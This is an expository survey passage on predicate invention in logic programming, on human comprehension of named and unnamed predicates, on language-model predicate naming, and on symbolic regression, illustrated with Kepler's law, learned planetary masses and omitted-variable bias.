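inv(Y,X) :- father(X,Y).
```

Here `inv` means "child of". Counting literals gives a learner no basis for choosing between the two versions. A reader who expects "parent" will read every fact about `inv` backwards.

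### Why the shortest program may use unfamiliar concepts

Accuracy alone gives a learner no reason to invent `parent`, since programs with and without it make the same predictions. A preference for short programs does, but which concept it favours depends on how the learner measures length and what clauses it may write. In the robot task, POPPI's shortest plan for 16 steps uses a concept of four steps to the right. Metagol's templates allow only two conditions per clause, so it builds the same journey from concepts of two, four and eight steps. For 12 steps, three blocks of four and four blocks of three both take nine literals, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them. These concepts are ways of factorising the number of steps in the task and do not describe the grid or the robot.

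Cropper and Morel compare predicate invention with Galileo's concept of acceleration and Joule's concept of thermal energy. Those concepts proved useful far beyond the observations that prompted them. A search over one set of examples cannot test whether an invented predicate will be useful beyond those examples.

In some subjects people have no settled concepts for a program to rediscover. As part of Michie's project, 13 chess specialists were asked to describe the main features of a 71-move win with a queen against two bishops, taken from a computer's table of perfect play. Three replied. One saw no special phases, and another described phases of 10, 33 and 28 moves. The third divided the win at moves 5, 24 and 60, but asked of these divisions, "we 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?" Replies like these could not be used to mark a program's own phases right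 or wrong. A better test would be whether players who learned the program's phases won the ending more often.

### Definitions found by compressing earlier programs

A learner can also look for concepts in programs it has already learned. If the same group of conditions keeps turning up, the learner defines a new condition that stands for the group and replaces each occurrence with it. Duce and CIGOL did this with the rules they were building. Cropper and Morel cite later methods that do it before or after the main learning, including Dumančić, Guns and Cropper's 2021 work on "knowledge refactoring".

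If a group of s conditions occurs r times, replacing it with a new predicate removes rs literals and adds r uses and a definition of s + 1 literals, so the saving is r(s − 1) − (s + 1). For example, a library of rules about inheritance and cousins might have a predicate for parent but none for grandparent. "Parent of a parent" is a group of two conditions, so the saving is r − 3. A learner that counts literals therefore invents `grandparent` if four rules contain the group, but not if only three do. The concept makes just as much sense in both cases, so whether the learner invents it depends on how often the tasks in the library happened to use it.

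Such definitions can make later tasks easier. Cropper and Dumančić describe a 2014 system by Lin and colleagues that learned to transform strings of text. It identified the easier problems in a set by itself, solved them and reused the solutions to solve harder ones, which produced a hierarchy of programs.

But each stored definition adds a predicate to the next search, which raises p in the formula above. One system, Forgetgol, addresses this by discarding definitions that the learner rarely uses. Choosing definitions by what they mean would be more selective, but *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) notes that when a predicate has no meaningful name, it is hard to tell what it is for or whether it can be reused.

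### Recent results

Two recent papers report large gains from invention, though both comparisons need careful interpretation. *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) combines an ILP system called PyGol with Z3, a solver that handles numerical constraints. In one set of tasks, the combined system must learn how influence spreads through a network. A typical rule is that A is active if A links to B, B links to C and C's score is above some threshold. PyGol invents the term `reach2` for the two links, and Z3 finds the threshold. Without invention, learning failed on every task except the simplest. With invention but without Z3, the system recovered the pattern of links but had poor accuracy because it could not adjust the threshold.

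The paper states that such rules cannot be represented without auxiliary predicates. But it prints this rule using only the links and the scores, so `reach2` must be needed because the learner can search only certain clauses. Stahl studied this kind of necessity. A learner that allowed longer clauses might not need the new predicate.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADVENT*, used language models to propose the missing predicates. The task was to learn nine types of poker hand, from one pair to a royal flush. To keep the models from relying on prior knowledge of poker, the researchers presented each hand as a train and each card as a carriage, with the card's suit as a shape and its rank as a load number. When asked what the data were about, one model identified a well-known puzzle about trains and did not mention poker.

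Their system first checks whether Aleph can find any rule that covers more than one example. If not, a language model receives five positive and two negative examples and writes a named predicate in Prolog. Prolog then runs the definition on a sample of examples. The model receives the positive and negative examples that the definition covers and can revise it, for up to three rounds. Aleph then learns a rule using the new predicate. A trial succeeded only if this rule was the correct one.

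| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0 of 9 types of hand |
| Language model's predicates, unchecked | 58% |
| Language model's predicates, checked by the model itself | 73% |
| Language model's predicates, checked by Prolog | 80% |
| The same, without definitions kept from earlier tasks | 67% |

The percentages are averages over seven models, with 45 trials each. Without checking, individual models ranged from 31% to 84%. Checking with Prolog clearly helped, but its advantage over the model's own criticism is less certain because the 95% intervals for 73% and 80% overlap.

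Aleph cannot invent predicates, so its score of zero shows that these tasks require some form of invention, but not that a language model is better at it than Metagol or POPPI. When the researchers gave each card a fixed position, Aleph alone learned six of the nine types, so part of the difficulty came from how they represented the cards. Even when disguised, the missing concepts were easy to put into words, such as "all carriages have the same shape". A language model has been trained on many descriptions of things that match or follow in sequence, and may do worse where the missing concept has no ordinary description.

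King regards predicate invention by language models as a research programme, not yet a solution. He recommends a similar division of labour, in which a language model proposes predicates and a logic system looks for contradictions and counterexamples. But he adds that formal checks establish only that a predicate is consistent with the stated premises, not that it corresponds to a real regularity in nature. Yu and colleagues could compare each learned rule with the rules of poker, but a scientist with a newly invented predicate has no known rules to compare it with and needs further experiments.

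## Terms without names and terms with wrong names

When a learner invents a predicate, the reader sees a symbol such as `inv` or `p39` and has to work out its meaning from the definition. This is easy if the definition has two lines and describes parents. It is less clear how much the right name helps a reader, or how much a wrong one hinders them.

### A family tree without kinship words

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* (2017), Schmid, Zeller and colleagues describe an experiment with 87 cognitive science students at Osnabrück who had all taken at least one Prolog course. Three students did not finish, and the researchers excluded six who answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions, so the analysis covers 78.

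Each student read four programs, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Every program called its relation `p`. The students then answered seven questions about each program, such as whether `p(bill,bob)` is true. Some students saw the words `father` and `mother` and a family tree with ordinary first names. For the others, the researchers replaced the two words with `q1` and `q2` and the first names with pairs of letters. Two of each student's programs used an extra predicate, `p1`, for parent, and the other two did not. Some students had to suggest a meaningful name for `p` before they answered the questions, and others did so afterwards.

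Most students found the ordinary kinship word, even when they had seen only `q1` and `q2`. Wrong names were often too narrow, such as "grandfather" for grandparent, or too broad, such as "related" for ancestor.

| Relation | Students with a correct name | Their mean score (out of 7) | Students with a wrong name | Their mean score (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
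| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

All four differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). The few students who gave no name scored lower still. Even so, students who gave a wrong name for one of the first three relations scored at least 70%, so a person can apply a rule fairly well while misdescribing it.

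The students came up with the names themselves, so answering the questions may have helped them find the right name, rather than the name helping them answer. Someone who has just answered seven questions about `p` has seen how it behaves and may recognise it for that reason. The researchers acknowledged this possibility in a longer account of the experiment in 2018.

People who read Prolog well would also tend to do better at both tasks. Suppose half of a class are strong readers who average 6.5 points and name the relation correctly 90% of the time, and the other half average 5 points and name it correctly 30% of the time. Even if the name doesn't affect anyone's answers, students who name the relation correctly will average 6.1 points and the rest 5.2, a gap about as large as the real one for great-grandparent.

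The conditions the researchers controlled are better evidence about causes. Contrary to their expectations, asking students to name `p` first did not raise scores in general. This counts against the idea that looking for a name helps, but it is a weaker test of whether having the right name helps, because some students who had to name `p` first chose a wrong name, and students in the other group may have named it in their heads. In a pilot study at Imperial College London, some students wrote names for the predicates on their papers before answering, without being told to.

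The words `father` and `mother` did seem to help. Average scores were higher with them than with `q1` and `q2` for all four programs, but the difference was significant only for grandfather (p = 0.03) and borderline for great-grandparent (p = 0.069). The result for grandfather has a further problem. In the version without `p1`, the paper defines a grandfather correctly, as the father of someone's father or mother. The version with `p1` has this clause instead:

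```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

Since `p1` means parent, this clause defines a parent of someone's father. It includes a father's mother and leaves out a mother's father. This may be only a misprint, but if students saw the clause in this form, those who read it correctly would have lost marks. That might help explain why so few students named this relation correctly, and why the effect of the kinship words on its scores depended on whether the program contained `p1` (p = 0.017).

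The invented predicate, `p1`, brought no general benefit. Schmid and colleagues had expected it to help most with great-grandparent, where it replaces eight clauses with three. It appeared to help there in only one condition, among students who saw `q1` and `q2` and named the relation afterwards. Their scores were about 1.6 points higher with `p1`, but the p-value was 0.09. The researchers point out that this was the hardest condition, so a shorter program might well matter most there. However, `p1` could have helped in any of four combinations of vocabulary and naming order. Even if it had no effect, there would be a 31% chance (1 − 0.91⁴) that at least one of four independent comparisons would reach 0.09. Each comparison also involved only about 20 students.

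### A disagreement about the results

Schmid and colleagues conclude that familiar names make programs easier to understand, and consider the benefit of predicate invention partly confirmed. Fürnkranz and colleagues are more sceptical, although they would have liked a positive result. They think a parity rule with intermediate concepts is much easier to understand than a flat list of clauses, and that the concepts probably need to be meaningful to the reader. But in their view, the experiment did not confirm this, because the kinship words did not consistently shorten answer times and the instruction to think of names did not help.

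Schmid and colleagues base their conclusion on scores, while the sceptical reading relies on times. Scores seem the better guide, since Fürnkranz and colleagues themselves define a more comprehensible model as one that people apply with fewer mistakes. By that definition, the evidence slightly favours familiar names. Both groups agree that the instruction to name `p` first brought no general benefit.

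In the version with kinship words, the relation was still named `p` and the invented predicate `p1`, although Fürnkranz and colleagues also say that all its predicates had meaningful names. The experiment compared `father` with `q1` but never `parent` with `p1`, so it doesn't show whether people understand a rule better after somebody names an invented predicate for them.

### Names in ordinary programs

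Programmers face a similar question, because a computer ignores the names of variables and functions just as it ignores the names of predicates. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017), in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, asked 72 professional developers to find mistakes in unfamiliar 15-line functions. Each developer worked with three kinds of name: full words such as `request`, abbreviations such as `rqs`, and single letters in alphabetical order. They found mistakes 19% faster on average when the names were full words, and their speed did not differ significantly between abbreviations and single letters.

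Every developer worked with all three kinds of name, so differences in skill between people can't explain the result, though they could in the family-tree experiment. But the researchers measured speed only among people who succeeded within three attempts. Each function also came with a comment at the top, which a learned rule usually lacks.

One of their examples suggests why it helps to use words as names. A login function should compare the entered username with the stored username, and the entered password with the stored password. A faulty version compares both with the stored username. If the names are words, the faulty comparison is `password == user`, which looks wrong immediately. With letters it becomes `p == u1`, and the reader has to look back to find out what `u1` contains. Similarly, a condition in a learned rule can only look out of place to an auditor who knows what it is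 about.

Later and parallel studies give less consistent results. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve...* (2018), a follow-up with 88 Java developers, reports that they found mistakes about 14% faster with longer, more descriptive names, though the effect was clear only among the more experienced. In contrast, Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues, in *Meaningful Identifier Names*, found no significant difference in understanding between versions of the same functions with different variable names. They argue that a single letter can carry meaning by convention, as `i` does for the counter in a loop. Logic programs also rely on such conventions, such as using X, Y and Z for the people in a clause, but no convention makes `p1` mean parent.

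These comparisons assume the full words are good ones. Avidan and Feitelson's *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017) tested names that programmers had chosen for working software. Nine professional developers tried to understand six functions, either with the original variable names or with meaningless single letters. For three of the functions, the original names brought no significant benefit. The researchers attribute this to poor or even misleading names.

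A real benefit could easily go undetected with only nine developers, so the result doesn't show that bad names are as bad as letters. Bad names could plausibly be worse, because a familiar word doesn't prompt a reader to look up its definition the way `p1` does.

### Names suggested by language models

Duce left naming to a human expert, but a large program may contain dozens of unnamed predicates. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Elisabetta Gentili and colleagues automate the task in three steps:

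1. Each of seven language models receives the rules with placeholders and suggests one name for each placeholder. The researchers ask three times, because a model's answers vary.
2. Each model chooses the best of its own suggestions.
3. Four of the models act as judges and score the chosen names. A correct and precise name gets 1, a name that is too general but still correct gets 0.5, and a wrong name gets 0. The name with the highest total wins.

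The models that judged the names had also suggested some of them. To check their scores, 14 people scored most of the same names on the same scale.

The researchers wrote most of the rules themselves and hid names they already knew. For the road network, they used a program that Popper had learned, with a predicate that Popper had invented.

| Rules | Unnamed predicates | Correct final names, all models together |
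|---|---|---|
| Co-authors of a paper | 1 | 7 of 7 |
| Family relations | 5 | 21 of 35 |
| Grandparent, with *parent* unnamed | 1 | 6 of 7 |
| Cousins, with *sibling* unnamed | 1 | 4 of 7 |
| Basic arithmetic | 16 | 77 of 112 |
| Least common multiple, with *product* and *quotient* unnamed | 2 | 4 of 14 |
| Routes in a road network | 1 | 4 of 6 |
| Chemical structures | 24 | undecided |

The totals combine models with very different scores. Excluding the roads and the chemistry, GPT-4o and o3-mini each named 25 of the 26 predicates correctly, while Falcon Mamba, a much smaller model, named one. Falcon Mamba's score on the arithmetic rules rose from 0 to 11 out of 16 when the researchers asked it about one predicate at a time, with the earlier ones already named. The same change slightly lowered the scores of two other small models.

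Asking several models and then voting sometimes rescued a name that most of them had missed. All four judges gave full marks to "lcm" for the arithmetic predicate that computes a least common multiple, although only two models had suggested it. But voting failed for a separate rule, which defined the least common multiple with the help of two hidden predicates, G and H, that had no definitions of their own:

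```
least_common_multiple(X,Y,Z) :-
    G(X,Y,V),
    greatest_common_divisor(X,Y,W),
    H(V,W,Z).
```

To find the least common multiple of 4 and 6, G multiplies them to get 24, and H divides 24 by their greatest common divisor, 2, to get 12. The judges preferred "computeLcmFromGcd" to "divide" as a name for H. Their choice describes what H does in this rule, but it would be baffling in any other rule that needed division. The 14 people preferred to name G and H after multiplication and division.

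The rule alone does not determine what G and H mean. It would also be true if G computed the least common multiple and H passed it on unchanged. People call G and H multiplication and division because they know how the calculation is usually done. If a learner had invented an unusual pair of predicates, the same habit would lead people to the wrong names.

Marking the names was not straightforward either. The researchers hid a predicate called "isDivisor" and counted "divides" as wrong, although "3 divides 12" and "3 is a divisor of 12" mean the same thing. Their concern about direction was justified, since several models produced "divisible", which reverses the relation. A short name for a relation often doesn't show the order of its arguments, as with `exclusively_powers` in the trial of circuit explanations.

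The researchers themselves suggest a loose name in an example about university departments. One learned rule gives a probability that a professor advises a student if both have worked on a project and an unnamed relation, `r_1_1`, links them to that project. The definition of `r_1_1` refers to a publication that came from the project and that both of them wrote. The researchers suggest calling this relation "collaborated on". A reader who sees that two people worked on a project and collaborated on it will think that the second condition adds nothing. "Published together from" would be clumsier, but it would keep the two conditions distinct.

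### Names for chemical structures

The hardest test used rules from a well-known dataset about chemicals that cause genetic mutations. The researchers hid the names of 24 predicates, including those for benzene, nitro groups and several arrangements of rings, and asked GPT-4o and o3-mini to replace them. Some suggestions were close to the originals. For many others, the researchers could not tell whether the names were meaningful and said a chemist would have to decide. They describe the method as unsuccessful on this dataset and partly blame the number of hidden names, which left the models with little context.

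The predicates for anthracene and phenanthrene illustrate the difficulty. Both molecules have three fused rings, in a straight line in anthracene and at an angle in phenanthrene. The rule for anthracene requires that no atom in the bond shared by the first two rings is bonded to an atom in the bond shared by the last two. GPT-4o named the anthracene predicate "fused_aromatic_tricycles_non_overlapping" and the phenanthrene predicate "fused_aromatic_tricycles_adjacent". If "non-overlapping" refers to the two shared bonds, it fits both molecules, because the bonds have no atom in common in either. o3-mini's names, which end in "no_bridge" and "with_bridge", at least reflect the condition that separates the two.

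An accurate description of this kind saves the reader from working through the clauses, but the word "anthracene" also lets a chemist draw on everything else they know about the substance. Some learned relations have no such word. Gentili and colleagues mention a 2018 system that explained the languages of films using their genres and a new relation between genres and languages. They name this relation "genre_lang", which identifies the two things it connects but not how it connects them.

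These results come from old models, and most of the tests took place in January and February 2025. When the researchers added the road network that summer, they used GPT-5 because they no longer had access to GPT-4o and o3-mini. Newer models would probably do better on the family and arithmetic rules, which resemble textbook examples that the models may have seen in training. There seems to be no later test of the same task. In the 2026 poker experiment by Yu and colleagues, language models wrote and named their own predicates, but the experiment measured whether the final rules were correct, not whether the names fitted.

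### Testing a name on new cases

One wrong name that a model suggested for the parent predicate was "ancestor". Of the 14 people who scored it, four gave it full marks and four gave it half. Half marks are understandable, because they are meant for names that are too general and every parent is an ancestor, but such names still mislead anyone who relies on them.

The 14 people saw the name and the rules together, so they could use the definition to decide what the name was supposed to mean. A stricter test would give one reader only the proposed name and another only the definition, with the name replaced by a meaningless symbol. Both would then answer the same questions about new cases. If the name fits, their answers should agree.

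Take Homer, Marge, Bart and Lisa from the Simpson family tree. The first reader has to say who is an ancestor of whom. The second applies this definition:

```
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
```

Both readers accept the same four pairs, each of the parents with each of the children, and reject the other 12, so "ancestor" passes the test perfectly on two generations. With the four grandparents included, the readers disagree about all eight pairs of grandparent and grandchild. For example, the first reader accepts Abe as an ancestor of Bart, but the second rejects the pair because Abe is neither Bart's mother nor his father.

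| Proposed name | Disagreements with two generations (16 pairs) | Disagreements with three generations (64 pairs) | Pairs accepted only by name, three generations | Pairs accepted only by definition, three generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ancestor | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Father | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Child | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The last two columns help diagnose the fault. "Ancestor" is too broad, because it adds pairs that the definition excludes. "Father" is too narrow, and "child" has the arguments in the wrong order.

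The choice of cases affects whether an experimenter finds the readers' disagreements. Even with three generations, the readers agree about "ancestor" on 56 of the 64 pairs (87.5%), mostly because both reject pairs of unrelated people. An experimenter who picked ten pairs at random would have a 24% chance of missing all eight disagreements. Concentrating on the 16 pairs that at least one reader is likely to accept is better, because the readers disagree on half of them.

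The same problem arises in the road network, where Popper's invented predicate, `inv1`, holds when a road or a one-way street leads directly from one place to another. Two models suggested "is_connected", which the researchers counted as correct and the judges gave the same average score as "directly_connected". But if a road runs from A to B and another from B to C, most people would say that A and C are connected, even though `inv1` does not hold between them. People also usually take "connected" to work in both directions, so the name is misleading for one-way streets too.

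A computer can apply the definition, so the answers don't depend on a person following its clauses correctly. Having a person apply it as well is still useful, because their mistakes show that the definition is hard to follow. Several people should judge cases using the name. If they disagree about a case, the name is too vague to settle it. Language models could screen out the worst names with little effort, but given the results of the circuit trial, they can't be treated as a substitute for people.

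A mismatch can mean either that the learned rule has a gap or that the name is bad. When CIGOL's user named `p39` "adjacent", the predicate's definition covered only two pairs of ranks, but someone who knew only the name would also have accepted 2 with 3. The name expressed what the user wanted, and the definition was incomplete. The two-clause definition of grandparent from the original Simpson tree would fail the test in the same way, since anyone who knew the word would count a father's mother.

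Schmid and colleagues suggest showing people who are slow to find a name examples of the predicate's behaviour, such as the pairs in a family tree for which it is true. The most useful examples would be those that fit one likely name but not another. For instance, a person choosing between "parent" and "ancestor" needs to see whether the predicate is true of a grandparent and grandchild.

This form of the test can't work for predicates that have facts but no definition, such as `father` in the parish register. People can check such a name only by comparing some of the entries with another source, such as birth records. Concepts that a neural network recognises in images also lack a written definition, so people would have to label the images themselves and compare their labels with the network's.

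## Equations that lack a quantity

The terms of an equation are quantities such as distance and time. Leaving out a predicate usually makes a rule longer or wrong, so a reader has some chance of noticing the omission. But an equation that lacks a quantity may still be short and fit its data almost perfectly.

### How the search for a formula works

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts the constants. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. *A unified framework for equation discovery and dynamic prediction of hysteretic systems* (2025) writes the goal as finding the formula h that minimises

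L(h) + λΩ(h)

Here L is the formula's error on the data, Ω is its complexity, and λ sets how much the error must fall to justify each extra unit of complexity.

A program usually stores a formula as an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. The formula a × √a has four nodes: the multiplication, the square root and two copies of a. Suppose the data are orbital periods (T) and distances from the Sun (a) in astronomical units, where one unit is roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The table compares three candidate formulas with NASA's periods in years.

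| Formula | Nodes | Mercury | Ceres | Pluto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual period | | 0.241 | 4.60 | 247.9 |
| T = a | 1 | 0.387 | 2.77 | 39.5 |
| T = a × a | 3 | 0.150 | 7.66 | 1,559 |
| T = a × √a | 4 | 0.241 | 4.60 | 248.1 |

Multiplying the last formula by 0.9995 brings Pluto's period even closer to the official figure. This reduces the sum of squared errors by about 0.014 but adds two nodes, so the search will keep the shorter formula only if λ, which a person has to choose, is above 0.007.

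According to King, genetic programming has been one of the most successful ways to search. The program starts with random trees, discards those with poor scores, swaps branches between the rest, changes some individual nodes and repeats. *Advancing Symbolic Discovery on Unsupervised Data* (2025) instead predicts a skeleton, a formula with blanks for its constants, and then fits the constants with a standard numerical method.

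The search is hard because there are many possible formulas. With ten symbols, there are 10¹³ strings of 13 symbols, although many are meaningless. A small change to a formula can also change its values greatly. Replacing × with + in a × √a cuts Pluto's predicted period from 248 years to 46. In *GenSR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that a formula's error is therefore a poor guide to which change to try next. They train a neural network to arrange formulas so that neighbours have similar symbols and similar values, and then search that arrangement.

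### Whether people can read a short formula

A formula can be short and still hard to follow. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tested this with an online survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They generated 1,000 random formulas and wrote two kinds of multiple-choice question about them. One kind asked for a formula's output or graph, such as the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28 (about −41). The other asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it is always defined.

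The researchers recruited people from their own institutes, Reddit and Twitter. Each of the 334 respondents answered eight questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with the same features, multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence, and fitted a readability score to the resulting 73 data points:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

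In this equation, ℓ is the number of symbols, n₁ is the number of operations, n₂ is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and n₃ is the number of times one of these directly contains another. Both x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and sin(√cos(√(x₁ × x₂))) have seven symbols, but the first scores 76 and the second 48. A search that penalises only length would treat them as equally readable.

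The score explains only about half of the variation in the survey results. It is also harder to interpret because it includes confidence, and Baer and colleagues' study of explanations found that people's ratings of their understanding tracked their accuracy only weakly. When Virgolin and colleagues used the score instead of length in a genetic search, they generally found more accurate formulas at the same point in the trade-off, often slightly longer but with fewer nested functions. The researchers considered these formulas easier to interpret but did not test them on people.

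The random formulas also weren't about anything, so the survey measured whether people could calculate with a formula, not whether they understood what it described. A formula containing the number 1,047 would get the same score whether or not readers knew where the number came from.

Most work on symbolic regression measures how understandable an equation is by counting its symbols or operations instead of testing it with readers. Science-Gym, a newer benchmark that King describes, requires an automated agent to design experiments and collect data before it infers an equation. This is a more realistic test of discovery, but finding an equation does not show that anyone can understand it.

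### The unexplained constant in Kepler's law

Johannes Kepler's third law says that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun:

T² = k a³

With T in years and a in astronomical units, k is 1, which is why a × √a worked above. The law also holds for Jupiter's moons, but with a very different constant. In the table below, the moons' distances come from JPL's *Planetary Satellite Mean Elements* and their periods from NASA's *Galilean Moons of Jupiter* (2009).

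| Body | Orbits | a (astronomical units) | T (years) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Sun | 0.3870 | 0.2409 | 1.001 |
| Pluto | Sun | 39.48 | 247.9 | 0.999 |
| Io | Jupiter | 0.002820 | 0.004843 | 1,046.5 |
| Europa | Jupiter | 0.004486 | 0.009722 | 1,047.0 |

Isaac Newton's theory explains the difference. A body in a circular orbit accelerates towards the centre at 4π²a/T². Gravity provides an acceleration of GM/a², where M is the mass of the central body and G is the gravitational constant. Setting these equal gives

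T² = (4π²/GM) a³

The constant k is therefore inversely proportional to the central body's mass, and in these units it equals the Sun's mass divided by the central body's mass. JPL's *Astrodynamic Parameters* lists GM for the Sun and for Jupiter with its moons, and their ratio is 1,047.35. The slightly lower values of k for Io and Europa come mostly from rounding and Jupiter's flattened shape.

Data on the planets alone would give a learner no reason to suspect a missing quantity, because the Sun's mass is the same for all of them. The gap appears when Jupiter's moons are added. If the learner then fits a single power of distance exactly to Io and the Earth, the exponent comes out at 0.908 instead of 1.5, and the formula gives Mercury a year of 154 days instead of 88. This error is easy to see, but a more flexible formula could hide it by switching from one constant to the other somewhere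 between the outermost moon's distance and Mercury's. That formula would fit all the data without including mass, but would fail for a moon of any other planet.

The calculation also depends on what the columns in the data mean. JPL's table also lists periods, which would give 1,039 for Io and 1,032 for Europa. Those periods are apparently the time from one closest approach to Jupiter to the next, while Kepler's law uses the time for a full circuit relative to the stars. Someone who assumed that "period" meant the same thing in both tables might conclude that Kepler's law was slightly wrong and add a correction to it.

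### Intrinsic properties in BACON

Langley reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that BACON, the early program that looked for constant ratios and products, rediscovered Kepler's third law. If two quantities rise together, BACON computes their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. A planet's distance from the sun, a, and its period, T, rise together, so BACON computes a/T. This ratio falls as a rises, so BACON multiplies a/T by a to get a²/T. That product rises as a/T falls, so BACON multiplies these two and gets a³/T², which is the same for every planet.

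This procedure needs numbers, so it can't work from the names of objects when an experiment's result depends on which battery or liquid was used. Later versions of BACON handled such cases by postulating an intrinsic property of each object, whose numerical value the program infers from the measurements.

Specific heat, the heat needed to warm a fixed amount of a substance by one degree, is an example. Suppose someone mixes 100 grams of water at 80°C with 100 grams of oil at 20°C, and the mixture settles at 60°C. The water has cooled by 20 degrees and the oil has warmed by 40, so the oil needs half as much heat per degree. If water's specific heat is set to 1, the oil's is 0.5. This number only restates the result until it is used to predict the temperature of a different mixture. For example, it predicts that 200 grams of the same oil at 20°C and 100 grams of water at 80°C will settle at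 50°C.

Bradshaw, Langley and Simon's *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* describes two ways to discover Black's law, which gives the final temperature when two substances are mixed. One uses intrinsic properties and the expectation that the law will treat both substances symmetrically. The other assumes more theory, including that something is conserved when the substances mix and that some quantities add up while others, such as temperature, don't.

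The constant k in Kepler's law can likewise be treated as an intrinsic property of the central body. Io's orbit gives a k of 1,046.5 for Jupiter. With that value, the law predicts the periods of Europa, Ganymede and Callisto to within 0.1%, so k is not specific to Io.

Someone still has to work out that k is the ratio of the bodies' masses, and a wrong interpretation can fit some of the data. Because k is higher for the smaller body and about a thousand Jupiters would fit inside the Sun, someone who knew only the Sun and Jupiter might think k was the ratio of their volumes. The Earth rules this out, since our Moon's orbit gives a k of about 330,000, whereas about 1.3 million Earths would fit inside the Sun. The ratio of the Sun's mass to the Earth's is about 333,000, and most of the remaining difference comes from the Moon's mass, which the simple formula ignores.

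### Learning the masses of the planets

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravitation and the masses together. They used 30 years of positions for 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their method had three stages:

1. A neural network computed a force for each of the 465 pairs of bodies. Each body also had one adjustable number. The program added up the forces on a body and divided by this number to get its acceleration. Training adjusted the numbers and the network until the accelerations matched the observations.
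2. A symbolic regression program called PySR looked for a formula that reproduced the network's forces. It tested over 100 million candidates and scored each by how much it reduced the error for the complexity it added. The best had the form of Newton's law, in which force is proportional to the product of two masses divided by the square of the distance.
3. The researchers replaced the network with this formula and fitted the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from about 9.1% to 1.6%.

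The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. Lemos and colleagues attribute this to the preference for simple formulas, since the network could fit small irregularities that are not part of the law.

The researchers gave each body one number, to be determined from the data, and put it where mass appears in Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration). The program therefore did not have to invent the concept of mass. They also supplied the distance between each pair of bodies as an input. Without it, the search could not have written the law it was looking for exactly, because calculating a distance from three coordinates takes a square root, and the search allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

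Much of the constraint on the masses comes from Newton's third law, under which two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite forces. Without it, the program could double its value for Jupiter's mass and every force on Jupiter, and no acceleration would change. The third law rules this out because doubling the Sun's pull on Jupiter would also double Jupiter's pull on the Sun, and the Sun's predicted motion would no longer match the data.

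The program could double all its mass values and forces without changing any acceleration. The orbits therefore determine only the ratios of the masses, and the researchers set the Sun's mass to 1 to choose a scale. Converting these ratios to kilograms requires G, which physicists measure in the laboratory. JPL gives G with an uncertainty of about 22 parts in a million, much larger than the uncertainty in GM for the Sun, so astronomers know GM more precisely than the Sun's mass.

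Some masses are hard to determine even as ratios. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so the only evidence for its mass is its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid barely affect anything else. The less a body influenced others, the larger the error in its estimated mass tended to be, with a correlation of −0.87 on a logarithmic scale after the masses were refitted. A table of learned masses would include both Phoebe and Jupiter, and a reader would need to know that the data hardly constrain Phoebe's mass.

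This is a good test of the method because the answer was already known, but the researchers therefore also knew which assumptions to build in. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes a case with no accepted law to check the result against, in which an earlier version of the method found a new formula for the concentration of dark matter in a simulation.

### When the missing quantity varies with a measured one

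Jupiter's mass is the same for all of its moons, so leaving it out affects the constant in Kepler's law but not the exponent. An omitted quantity does more harm when it varies along with a measured one. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias.

Suppose that the length of a hospital stay depends on how ill a patient is and on how many tablets they take each day:

days = 4 + 0.3 × severity − tablets

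Each tablet shortens the stay by one day. But doctors give more tablets to sicker patients, and the hospital's data do not include severity.

| Patient | Tablets | Severity (not recorded) | Days in hospital | Days from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 11 | 5.3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 19 | 5.7 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 29 | 6.7 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 41 | 8.3 | 8 |

The straight line that best fits tablets and days is

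days = 4 + 0.5 × tablets

The learned equation is never off by more than 0.3 days and explains 93% of the variation. It is also shorter than the true formula, and every term has a familiar name. But anyone who reads it as advice will stop giving the tablets, because each one seems to add half a day to the stay.

The size of the error follows from the two relationships. In this table, severity rises by an average of 5 points per extra tablet, and each point adds 0.3 days. The fitted coefficient combines the effect of the tablet with the effect of the illness that comes with it:

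−1 + 0.3 × 5 = +0.5

If the true formula is y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ plus a constant, and x₂ rises by an average of d for each unit of x₁, then a fit that leaves out x₂ gives x₁ a coefficient of b₁ + b₂d. The bias, b₂d, is zero if x₂ has no effect on y (b₂ = 0) or no linear relationship with x₁ (d = 0).

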